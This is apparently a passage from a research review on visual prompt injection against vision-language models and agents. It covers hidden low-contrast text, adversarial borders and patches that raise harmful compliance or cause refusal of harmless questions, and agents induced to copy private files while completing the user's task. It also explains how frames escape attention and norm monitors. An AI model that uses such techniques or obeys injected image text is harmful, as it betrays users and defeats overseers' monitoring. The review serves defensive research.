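Halving the contrast of text halves the letters' contribution to the first layer's output but doesn't change its direction, so the model still has information about their shapes. Later layers rescale their inputs and can amplify this weak signal if the background doesn't obscure it. Blank paper interferes very little, but grass and fur can obscure faint letters because they vary more from pixel to pixel than the letters do. Shrinking the text merges strokes, and amplification can't separate them.

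Zhu's main experiment fits this account. It used 500 photographs of cats and dogs, resized to 672 by 672 pixels, and asked LLaVA-NeXT 72B to choose the animal's breed from four options. An algorithm added text naming a wrong breed in the part of the photograph with the most uniform colour, and changed each colour value by no more than a fixed number of steps out of 255. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer, in percent, with one copy of the text:

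| Largest change per colour value | 10-pixel text | 20-pixel text | 30-pixel text | 50-pixel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps (3%) | 4.8 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 17.4 |
| 16 steps (6%) | 6.8 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 37.6 |
| 32 steps (13%) | 8.4 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |

Without any added text, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would have picked a given wrong option in about 3% of cases. Text in a 10-pixel font raised that rate only slightly, even at four times the contrast. 30-pixel text led the model to pick the intended wrong option in a quarter of cases at a contrast that Zhu describes as really hard to notice. The largest text did worse at low contrast, apparently because it needs a larger area of uniform colour than many photographs contain. Repeating the text four times raised the best results to 35.2%, 65.4% and 76.6%.

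The Cisco results are consistent with this for plain backgrounds. Halving the contrast of 20-pixel text changed compliance by at most about three percentage points in any of the four models. Heavy blur, which unlike lower contrast merges the strokes of letters, reduced compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more varied photographs and tried to hide instructions from people while keeping them readable for GPT-4-turbo. The model received only the image, with no user request, which makes the task easier for the attacker. The researchers first varied the size of bright purple text in the centre of the image, with 800 queries at each size. Success rose from 0% at the smallest size to 10% at twice that size and 38% at three times. They then made the text a similar colour to its surroundings.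 When every letter pixel followed the texture beneath it, at most 10% of attempts worked. When the whole text was one colour, slightly brighter than the average of a fairly uniform region, the best version reached 64%. Part of that gain came from the wording, since the same colours with a simpler instruction reached 41%.

These studies conflict with the results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ignored the faintest text entirely. The newer models may have learned not to follow instructions in images. The tasks were also very different, since picking the wrong dog breed from a list is much easier than calling a tool with exact arguments against the user's wishes. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro is also recent, and it did not ignore faint text even when the task was demanding.

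### Why people miss text that a model reads

A person who looks straight at one of these signs can usually read it if a model can. Ling and colleagues had ten volunteers rate the signs' legibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The volunteers gave signs that covered 5% of the view a 4, although several models failed on them. They gave signs tilted by 45 degrees a 5, while the attack's success rate fell to between 34% and 65%.

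People rarely look directly at every part of a page. Their sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so they have to move their eyes to read anything outside it. Someone who lets an agent work alone may never look at the screenshot. A vision encoder, by contrast, processes the corner of a page at the same resolution as the headline.

Colour can widen the gap between what a person sees and what the model receives. The eye picks out fine detail mainly from differences in brightness, and blue light contributes little to brightness, about 7% in the standard formula for computer screens. For example, text with red, green and blue values of 255, 255 and 200 is less than 4% brighter than a yellow background with values of 255, 255 and 100, so small letters are very hard to see. In the blue channel, one of the three that the model receives, the text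 and background differ by 39% of the full range.

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack using faint text on Perplexity's browser Comet, which people were already using. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. Comet let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the built-in assistant about it. The researchers made a page with instructions in faint light blue on yellow. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant followed the instructions and used its browser tools for the attacker's purposes. The researchers reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. They did not attack real users, and they gave no success rate.

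They also could not tell how the assistant had read the text, because Comet's code is not public. Separate text-recognition software may have extracted the words and passed them on as ordinary text. If so, the text only had to be legible to that software, and a monitor that read activations only at the image positions could not have caught the instruction.

None of the experiments on size and contrast measured whether people noticed the text during normal use. Zhu and Nagaraja and colleagues judged visibility themselves or limited the change in pixel values, and the volunteers rated legibility. There is therefore weaker evidence that a given line is inconspicuous than that a model obeyed it.

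### Where in the image the text sits

Most of these studies did not test margins at all:

| Study | Position of the text | Does it test a margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Top, centre, left or right of a document | Partly: no bottom edge or corners |
| Kimura and colleagues | White strip added above a photograph | Yes, but only at the top |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Across the whole image | No |
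| Zhu | Area with the most uniform colour | Only by chance |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Centre for the size test, large uniform regions for the colour test | No |
| Ling and colleagues | On a sign within the scene | No |

An older study, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), has the widest coverage. It divided images into a four-by-four grid and placed a misleading word in each of the sixteen cells in turn, including the corners. It tested two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, using 500 photographs for the object-recognition task. The word lowered accuracy considerably in every position, and most near the centre, in the second row and second column. Even 6-pixel text lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. But the models only had to choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which is weaker evidence than if they had carried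 out an instruction placed in the corner.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, instructions were much more effective at the top of the page than elsewhere, but the reason is uncertain. One possible explanation is the order of the image's tokens, which usually runs from top to bottom. Tokens gather information only from earlier positions, so information from a line at the top can spread to the tokens for the rest of the page, while information from a footnote can reach only what follows it. Layout is a simpler explanation, since a line across the middle may run into other print and a line in a narrow side margin may have to break into short pieces. A test at the bottom edge would help to decide between these explanations, because a footer is as clear of other print as a header but comes last in the sequence.

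Nagaraja and colleagues preferred the top right and the bottom middle of photographs because these positions had worked best with GPT-4-turbo, but they published no figures for this. Ling and colleagues tested the same sign in three places and found a modest difference, with success rates of 70%, 82% and 87%. The highest rate was in the region that got the most attention from a CLIP model.

*EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that position matters much. It varied the position, size and colour of fake pop-ups in 100 tasks while keeping the message the same, and their success rate varied by only 6.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.7 for GPT-4V. Changing the message raised the rate from 16.2% to 68.4% and from 23.6% to 61.4%, respectively. The paper concludes that appearance matters little once a pop-up is visible. This agrees with the plateau in the Cisco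 study, but it cannot be applied to a pale footnote, because a pop-up is designed to get attention wherever it appears.

### Text that looks as if it belongs

An attacker can also make text inconspicuous without making it small or faint, for example by writing it as one more customer review on a shopping page. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,111 altered screenshots from ten mobile apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. The misleading text matched the app's own style and appeared where users can normally write, such as in comments, reviews and profiles. Five models served as agents with an ordinary task to complete, and they took the attacker's action instead in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases, depending on the model. Averaged across the five models, the rate ranged from 20% for TikTok to 43% for Amazon.

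Human raters gave the altered screenshots an average of 3.02 out of 5 for realism, so many were far from perfect, but realism had almost no correlation with attack success (−0.03). Making text smaller or fainter usually makes an attack harder to notice but less successful, while making the text look more natural doesn't seem to reduce success. A minimum size or contrast for text would therefore block the pale footnote but not the fake review.

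### What the system cards report

AI companies publish some results on prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, which can differ widely. According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, where the model also reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on.

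Later figures are much lower, at least with safeguards. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the next model, Claude Opus 5, as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, but only when a product setting called Auto Mode was on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

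In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate also depended on how the attack arrived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content.

These figures do not establish how well the models resist small or faint text in images. A browser agent may receive a page's text directly as well as a screenshot of it, and the published rates do not separate attacks read from the text from those read from the screenshot. The rates with safeguards also apply to the whole product, so a low rate may mean that the model ignored the instruction or that another component stopped it.

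## How borders and small patches without readable text steer a model

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without writing anything in the image, by adding a computed pattern of colours that looks to a person like noise, a sticker or a decorative border. A filter that searches images for written instructions will not catch the pattern.

Researchers first showed this on image classifiers, networks that choose one label for a photograph. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker and put it on a table next to a banana. The classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. The pattern also worked on other photographs and in other positions, because the researchers had not fitted it to one scene. They suggested that a classifier has to find the most salient object in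 view, and that the patch is much more salient to the network than any real object.

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, left the photograph alone and put a thin coloured border around it. They used the same border for every photograph. The table shows how often ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, still gave the right label:

| Width of the border | Share of the image | Accuracy with a border of random noise | Accuracy with the computed border |
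|---|---|---|---|
| No border | 0% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 1 pixel | under 2% | 70.1% | 10.5% |
| 2 pixels | under 3.5% | 67.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 pixels | under 7% | 67.3% | 0.1% |

Random noise lowered accuracy by at most nine percentage points, so the specific pattern caused nearly all the damage. Heat maps also showed that the regions contributing most to the label shifted from the object to the border.

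### A picture frame that changes a model's replies

An altered border can steer a vision-language model's whole reply, not just change a classifier's label. Bissenali and colleagues shrank a photograph slightly to fit inside an ordinary-looking picture frame, then altered only the frame's colours, changing each colour value by at most 32 steps out of 255. The frame takes up 60 of Qwen2.5-VL's 256 visual tokens. Each frame targets one model and one behaviour, and it also works with photographs and questions that were not used to make it.

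The rise in harmful compliance from 0.05 to 0.39 is an average over nine models, measured on 313 harmful requests. The score measures how useful the replies would be to someone with bad intentions. On another set of 100 requests, three of the models gave harmful replies an average of 5.3% of the time at baseline and 52.3% with the frame. An older attack that shows the model a picture of the typed request reached 17.0%, and another that replaces the whole photograph with a computed image reached 45.7%. The computed image was more effective than the frame on Qwen2.5-VL (84% against 56%) but less effective on the other two models.

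A different frame makes Qwen2.5-VL refuse harmless questions about photographs. When the researchers altered the frame's colours, accuracy on three sets of questions fell from 81.5% to 1.5%, from 69.6% to 8.6% and from 59.6% to 0.2%.

A user would notice a model that refuses everything, but might not notice one that gives wrong answers. Bissenali and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to make a third frame that causes wrong answers, then tested it on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL, one for coding and one for mathematics. Accuracy fell by 21 to 39 percentage points on four tests, while the share of invalid answers rose by at most 0.6 points. On school-level maths problems, for example, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 59.2%, although the framed photograph was unrelated to the problems.

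Making the compliance frame half as wide reduced it from 23% to 12.1% of the image and left most of the effect. The average score on three models fell from 0.39 to 0.32. The narrower frame is half a token wide, so it still touches all 60 tokens and controls half the pixels in each. The result therefore doesn't show that half as many tokens would be enough. The score fell on Qwen2.5-VL and Ministral 3 but rose on Gemma 3, from 0.32 to 0.40. Full-width frames made for Qwen2.5-VL with different settings scored from 0.29 to 0.56, so some of the differences may not be due to width.

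Bissenali and colleagues showed 15 volunteers pairs of images and asked which image in each pair looked more suspicious. When the two images were the same photograph in an altered frame and in the original frame, the volunteers picked the altered one in 60% of 60 comparisons (95% confidence interval 43% to 77%). The interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference, so the study is too small to tell whether the altered frames look as harmless as the originals or noticeably odd. At the upper end of the interval, the altered frames would be about as suspicious as the least conspicuous of four older attacks. The volunteers picked images from those attacks over an ordinary frame in 75% to 94% of comparisons.

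Unlike pale text, the frame is visible to anyone who looks at the photograph, but they may not realise that the frame's colours affect the model.

The attack has important limits. It requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, and Bissenali and colleagues state that it does not apply to closed models available only through a company's servers. However, the test on the coding and maths models suggests that the weights of a public base model can be enough to attack models derived from it. The frame must also line up with the model's grid of tokens, so moving the image by two pixels removes most of the effect. The frame takes up almost a quarter of the visual tokens, which is a lot for content that a person would call marginal. The results are direct evidence about borders, but not about a small mark in one corner.

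A frame would also be hard to use against an agent that works from screenshots. The outermost pixels of a screenshot usually show the browser or the operating system, which a hostile web page cannot alter. The page could show a framed picture, but the frame would be only a small part of the screenshot.

### One internal direction carries most of the effect

Researchers can often change a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses requests, by shifting its activations along one direction, called a *steering direction*. Bissenali and colleagues designed each frame to shift the activations along the steering direction for its target behaviour, then tested whether the frame's effect depended on that shift.

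If *h* is an activation and *v* is a vector of length 1 that points in the steering direction, the product v · h measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The researchers replaced the activation with

h′ = h + (c − v · h) v

where *c* is the average value of v · h with the unaltered frame. This *pinning* holds the activation at its normal value in one direction and leaves it unchanged in every other. They applied it at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL, both while the model processed the input and while it wrote its reply. One of the two frames in the test makes the model adopt an "evil" persona, and the other is the refusal frame:

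| Condition | Misaligned replies, "evil" frame | Correct answers, refusal frame |
|---|---|---|
| Altered frame, nothing pinned | 66.6% | 4.2% |
| Altered frame, its own direction pinned | 4.9% | 57.8% |
| Altered frame, the other frame's direction pinned | 62.5% | 6.6% |
| Altered frame, larger change along a random direction | 79.7% | 13.8% |
| Unaltered frame, direction pinned | 0.5% | 65.4% |

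Pinning the right direction undid 93% of the "evil" frame's effect and 87% of the refusal frame's. Pinning other directions made little difference, and pinning did no harm when the frame was unaltered. This is strong evidence that each frame works mainly through a single direction out of thousands. The researchers did not test the compliance frame this way. They also built the frames to act on these directions, so patches made in another way may work differently.

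The result gives defenders who can read the model's activations a quantity to monitor. Probes on a frame's own direction detect most uses of that frame, but the compliance frame also keeps a probe for harmful requests from detecting them.

### From a patch on a web page to a completed action

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested patches inside web pages, where an attacker could more easily put them. An agent doing an ordinary computer task visited a page that contained what looked like a normal picture. The researchers had altered the picture to make the agent run their command, such as one to copy a private file or stop a service. They controlled the pages and ran everything on isolated machines.

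The picture measured 700 by 500 pixels, which is 17% of a full-HD screen, so this was not a small patch. The experiment covered 15 attack goals, two kinds of page and four ordinary tasks. That makes 120 cases for each of five open models, with separate patches for each model. The researchers recorded how far each attack got:

| Model | Model's output contained the command | Agent software accepted it as an action | The intended change took place |
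|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

An attack that reached the model's output thus led to the intended change less than a quarter of the time. Some outputs were malformed, so the agent software could not turn them into actions. In other cases, the agent typed into the wrong window or did things in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues also note that displaying a patch on a live page slightly changes its pixels, which may explain part of the loss between the first two stages.

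The attack always changed UI-TARS's output but never caused the intended damage, mainly because the agent carried out the command poorly. These failures are not a dependable defence, since a more capable agent might well complete the attack. An alarm from an activation-based monitor would be correct in all of these cases, because the patch had already changed what the model wrote.

In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then went back to installing the software its user had asked for. Checking whether the agent finished its task would not have revealed the attack.

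The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect: all four ordinary tasks required the agent to open a terminal, so the malicious command departed less from the agent's usual behaviour than it would for an agent that only browses. The patches were also sensitive to position. In a separate test, a patch produced the target output in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. Random patterns and harmless pictures at the original position did not produce the target output.

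### Do patches stand out inside the model?

If a patch changes a model's output by attracting unusual attention or producing unusually large activations, a monitor could look for those signs. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, replaced one of a photograph's 196 image patches, a 16-by-16-pixel square covering 0.5% of its area, with a computed pattern. The pattern fooled a small vision transformer 61.5% of the time and a convolutional network of similar size 30.6% of the time. Convolutional networks are an older design in which each position mainly reflects its own surroundings. Patches in the corners worked about as well as those in the centre against the transformer, whereas the convolutional network was most vulnerable in the centre. A pattern at the edge of an image therefore has much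 more influence on a vision transformer than on a convolutional network.

Ordinary damage such as noise or blur had the opposite effect. Even with 32 damaged squares, the transformer misclassified only 1.8% of the photographs. Its attention maps showed low attention to damaged squares and high attention to computed ones, so looking unusual was not enough for a square to draw the transformer's attention.

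Gu and colleagues also measured how sensitive the transformer's answer was to each pixel. The computed square accounted for 2.2% of the total sensitivity, about four times its share of the area. The pixel to which the answer was most sensitive was inside the square in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. A monitor that looked only for that pixel would therefore miss the square in about 90% of cases.

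To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers flattened it. They divided every raw attention score *z* by a number *T* greater than 1 before the softmax:

weight of token j = exp(zⱼ / T) / sum over all tokens k of exp(zₖ / T)

When *T* is 2, a token whose raw score is 6 points higher than each of the other 255 gets 7% of the weight instead of 61%. Flattening the weights made the transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean photographs. This supports the view that a patch gains much of its influence by attracting attention.

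Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that ordinary patches hardly affect attention at all. A token has two routes to influence: it can attract more attention, or it can pass on different content to the tokens that attend to it. The researchers calculated that standard methods for making patches respond about 20 times more strongly to the content route. They then made patches that attract attention on purpose, each covering a single square in the top left corner, and tested them on 1,000 photographs:

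| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | Accuracy without a patch | With an ordinary patch | With an attention-attracting patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, patch covers 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Larger images, patch covers 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

Attracting the model's attention made the patches more effective, but ordinary patches already destroyed most of its accuracy. Patches that attract attention can also cause errors far from where they are placed. In one object detection model, a corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the researchers ignored errors near the patch.

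The evidence does not fully resolve the two studies' conflict over ordinary patches. Gu and colleagues' sensitivity figures can't separate the two routes, because a pixel can affect the answer through either one, but their attention maps and the flattening test point to attention. Gu and colleagues also refined their patches for much longer, which may have let small effects on attention build up. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, agrees with them, describing patches as often hijacking attention in vision transformers.

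Saliency maps, which highlight the regions that seem to have determined a classifier's answer, give similarly mixed evidence. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, found that ordinary patches covering 8% of an image received 76% of the total highlighting. They also showed that a patch can change the answer without being highlighted, so a map with no suspicious highlighting does not prove the image is safe.

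### When large activations give a patch away

The best evidence that activation strength can help a defender comes from convolutional networks. Many of these end by averaging the feature vectors from all positions in the image, so a patch that affects only a few positions has to produce very long vectors to outweigh the rest.

For example, ResNet-50 averages 49 positions. Suppose a patch affects 12 of them and makes their vectors point to "toaster" with length *L*, while the other 37 point to "banana" with length 1. "Toaster" wins only if

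12 × L > 37 × 1, or L > 3.1

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured this effect in ResNet-50 with patches that covered 5% of the image. In the last layer, the change at the centre of the patch was 3.4 times as long as the average vector in a clean image. In an earlier layer, the ratio was only 1.05, so the change grew in relative size as it passed through the network.

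They then added a step that shortens every vector longer than 1.1 times the average. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy under patch attack from 0.3% to 59.6%, even though the researchers made new patches specifically against the defended network. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses similar reasoning in networks whose features each depend on a small part of the image. A patch can corrupt only a few of those features, so it must make their values abnormally high, and the defence finds and masks the affected region.

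Long, thin patches are harder to suppress because their influence spreads over more positions. Accuracy under attack was 58.3% with a square patch and 55.4% with a patch four times as wide as it was high, using a slightly stricter limit on vector length. This drop in accuracy is small, but a border is much more spread out than either patch.

The case for monitoring norms is weaker in a vision-language model, because its language model can attend to a single visual token of ordinary norm instead of averaging them all. A patch with 3.4 times the usual norm would also rank below the high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in large vision transformers. A monitor might still detect the patch by comparing the norm at each position with that position's normal range, instead of looking for the largest norm in the image. Some of the researchers who developed the clipping method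 later restricted attention instead, in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

### Why a border can be less conspicuous than a patch

A border can spread its influence over many tokens, so no single token has to stand out. Suppose an attacker wants half of one attention head's weight in an image with 256 tokens. If the attacker controls one token, its raw score must be higher than the others' by

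ln(255) ≈ 5.5

If the attacker controls a frame of 60 tokens, each needs an advantage of only

ln(196 / 60) ≈ 1.2

The single patch token would get 50% of the attention weight, 128 times the average. Each frame token would get 0.8%, about twice the average. A monitor that looks for one token with extreme attention would easily find the patch but could miss the frame. Adding up the attention along the whole border would reveal the frame.

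The norm may change even less. If a frame shifts an activation at right angles by a fifth of its length, the activation becomes only 2% longer (√(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02). A compliance frame removes part of the activation along the refusal direction, which could shorten it. Bissenali and colleagues measured movement along steering directions, but not the attention that the frame's tokens receive or the norms of those tokens. Their results show that a border can change behaviour and which direction accounts for much of the effect, but not how much the border stands out in attention or norm.

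## How token pruning chooses which parts of an image to discard

The border of an image still reaches the model even if a monitor misses it. Token pruning can keep it out, because pruning uses scores much like a monitor's to select which visual tokens the model keeps.

Pruning can greatly reduce computation. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 visual tokens, usually far more than the user's question contains, and the computation required for attention grows with the square of the total number of tokens. In *Evading Visual Aphasia*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used their own pruning method to keep only 128 of the 576. Processing time fell from 167.5 to 77.9 milliseconds, while the model kept 98.6% of its average benchmark performance.

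### The general rule

*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pruning method by three choices: the layers at which it prunes, the way it scores visual tokens and the fraction it keeps. If the image started with *N* visual tokens and the method keeps a fraction *r*, then

kept tokens = the K visual tokens with the highest scores, where K = r × N, rounded up

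The software deletes the unselected image tokens, puts the others back in their original order and leaves the text tokens unchanged. Later layers cannot recover a deleted token.

Suppose a method keeps 57 of the screenshot's 256 visual tokens, or 22%. The pale line of text in the bottom margin takes up 16 tokens. If the method chose at random, three or four of those 16 would survive on average, leaving only fragments of the sentence. The actual number depends on the method's scoring rule.

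### Scores from attention within the image

VisionZip and FasterVLM score the tokens before the language model receives them. In an encoder with a summary token, the score is typically

score(j) = attention from the summary token to patch j, added up over the attention heads

In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average this formula over three late layers to approximate how several pruning methods rank patches. Qwen3-VL's encoder has no summary token, so for that model they use the average attention that each patch receives from the others.

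FasterVLM drops the tokens with the lowest scores, while VisionZip merges them into a few tokens. When Li and colleagues limited VisionZip to 64 tokens for LLaVA-1.5, it kept 54 tokens intact and merged the other 522 into 10, or about 52 into each.

These scores don't depend on the user's question, so asking about the line in the margin doesn't raise its score. The encoder's reading heads may raise it, but the sum also includes many heads with no preference for text, and some blank high-norm patches compete for the same places. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) reports that summary-token attention mostly favours visually prominent objects, so a bold banner has a better chance of being kept than pale small print. If VisionZip merges the small print with dozens of other patches, the letters probably become illegible, although a trace of them remains.

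### Scores from the user's text

FastV and SparseVLM prune inside the language model, where the visual tokens and the user's words are together. Zhang and colleagues give the general form as

score(j) = average attention from the chosen text tokens to visual token j

The methods discard different tokens. SparseVLM selects the prompt words that relate to the image and averages their attention. It prunes at several layers and recycles some of the discarded information. FastV prunes once, usually after the second layer.

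Researchers describe FastV's score in different ways. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the attention a visual token receives from the position where the model produces its output. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average attention a visual token receives from every later token, including other visual tokens. Under the second definition, the user's question may have little influence on the score, because most of the later tokens usually come from the image.

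If the user asks for a summary of the article, most of the attention from the words in that request should go to the article. The line in the margin would then get a low score, and pruning would probably remove it. Pruning is more likely to keep the line if the user asks for a transcription of the whole page.

Token pruning can discard text even when the user asks about it. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a photograph shows a large camel and, on the left, a small café sign, and the user asks for the café's name. FastV discarded the sign, and the model answered "The Camel Cafe". The unpruned model also got the name wrong, so this example does not prove that pruning caused the error.

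### Learned queries that blend every token

LLaVA-Mini does not rank tokens. It passes a single visual token to the language model, and it builds that token with a query *q* that it learned during training:

blended token = sum over j of weight(j) × vⱼ

Here *vⱼ* is the information that visual token *j* passes on, and its weight is its attention score from *q*. Every weight is positive, so the blend always includes some of the margin text. With equal weights, the bottom row of LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid would contribute 4.2% of the blend. But the blend is a single vector representing the whole picture, so the wording of a footnote may well be lost.

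Before compression, LLaVA-Mini also lets the user's text tokens gather information from all the visual tokens. An instruction in the margin could therefore affect the answer through the text tokens, even if a probe did not detect it in the blended token.

### Different criteria keep different tokens

Other methods try to keep a varied set of tokens instead of the highest-scoring ones. Song and colleagues compared summary-token attention with a criterion that favours variety and relevance to the question. The two gave broadly similar accuracy on four tests but often kept different tokens. When each method kept 128 tokens, roughly 60 to 70 were the same, and when each kept 64, roughly 20 to 26 were. Both overlaps are well above the 28 and 7 expected by chance.

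For ordinary questions, this disagreement matters little because an image usually contains the same evidence in several places. But a line of small print appears only once, so of two systems with the same model and almost the same benchmark scores, one may keep it and the other discard it.

### Why the bottom of the image tends to survive

Scores based on the user's text have a strong position bias. The bottom row of the image usually comes last among the visual tokens, closest to the user's question. Zhao and colleagues found that visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 get more attention the later they come, regardless of what they show. They fitted this trend with the curve

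f(x) = μ × e^(σx)

where *x* runs from 0 for the first visual token to 1 for the last, μ sets the overall level, and σ is the strength of the bias. They fitted the same kind of curve to how often each position survived pruning. The table converts their results on a set of questions about photographs into ratios between the last position and the first:

| Pruning method | Attention, last position relative to first | Survival, last relative to first | Survival after correction |
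|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 2.5 times | 13 times | 0.9 times |
| PyramidDrop | 3.6 times | 12 times | 1.4 times |
| SparseVLM | 3.9 times | 7 times | 1.2 times |
| HiMAP | 2.7 times | 18 times | 1.4 times |

The bias in survival is larger because pruning either keeps a token or discards it. When a method keeps only about the top fifth of tokens, a moderate boost lifts many of those at the bottom of the image above the cut-off.

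Pruning probably favours tokens at the bottom of the image because language models favour recent tokens. They learn from text, where the latest words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. Many also use rotary position encoding, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) reports that leaving this encoding out of the ranking removes the preference for tokens at the bottom and improves the selection. It also reports better selections when pruning happens at a later layer or keeps some tokens spread evenly over the image.

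Zhao and colleagues got less encouraging results when they made the same change to FastV. Its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4, although four of the ten scores improved, including the one for reading text in photographs. *Feather the Throttle* measured whether the kept tokens covered the object in question, while Zhao and colleagues scored the model's answers. They argue that the preference for recent tokens also comes from training, so changing the position encoding cannot remove all of it.

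LLaVA-1.5 adds another distortion by padding non-square photographs with blank strips, whose tokens attract unusually high attention. Changing the padding's colour or filling it with random noise made little difference. In one example, SparseVLM kept padding near the bottom of the image and discarded the digits 2, 3 and 4 on a ruler, which the model needed for its answer.

Zhao and colleagues corrected both problems by dividing each attention score by the fitted curve and setting padding scores to zero. With 128 tokens left, this raised FastV's average from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. Most of FastV's accuracy loss therefore came from keeping the wrong tokens rather than too few.

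The uncorrected ranking favors footers. Suppose a headline at the top of a page is twice as relevant to the user's question as a footer. If position alone gives the footer 2.5 times the headline's attention, the footer still scores 25% higher. A hostile line at the bottom may thus survive pruning because of its position, an advantage it would not have at the top. Correcting the bias removes this advantage and also makes the model more accurate. However, none of these experiments measured how much hostile text placed in the margin survives.

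### How well early scores predict what matters later

FastV decides after two layers, before the model has done most of its work. Ma and colleagues checked how well these early scores hold up. They ran LLaVA-1.5 without pruning on 2,000 examples from seven benchmarks, noted which tokens FastV would have discarded after layer 2, and counted how many of them later ranked among the top *K*. The share peaked between layers 20 and 28. The last column follows from their figures:

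| Tokens kept (K) | Discarded tokens that later reach the top K | Expected if early scores were useless | Share of the later top K that FastV would have discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13.5% | 22.2% | 47% |
| 192 | 20.3% | 33.3% | 41% |
| 288 | 31.0% | 50.0% | 31% |

The early scores are clearly better than chance, but pruning by them with a budget of 128 tokens would still discard almost half of the tokens that rank highest later.

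Ma and colleagues call these tokens semantically important, but their measurement doesn't establish that, since Kang and colleagues found tokens in the same model that get high attention and contribute little. Accuracy results are more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues had FastV keep 128 tokens and varied the layer at which it pruned. Accuracy on questions about text in photographs was 55.6% when it pruned after layer 1, 56.9% after layer 2 and 58.0% after layer 16, compared with 58.2% without pruning. Pruning later avoids almost all of the loss but saves less computation.

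This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better scores, because by layer 16 the text tokens have also had time to gather information from the whole image. The model may no longer need the tokens it discards.

Kim and colleagues asked whether tokens with little meaning of their own can still matter. They used Fan and colleagues' classification, which separates image-specific tokens from "dead" tokens, which look almost the same in every image. They protected one type at a time from pruning while the model kept half of its visual tokens. Protecting image-specific tokens raised average performance by 1.1% to 1.3% with all three pruning methods. Protecting dead tokens raised it by 0.93% with DivPrune, which keeps a varied set of tokens, but made almost no difference with FastV or with DART, which removes near-duplicates.

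Each dead token gets little attention, but there are so many that together they get about as much as the image-specific ones. Removing most of them could therefore disturb how attention spreads over the remaining tokens, though Kim and colleagues caution that their results do not prove this causal role. The small gain from protecting dead tokens may instead come from losing other tokens, which DivPrune must discard to stay within a fixed budget.

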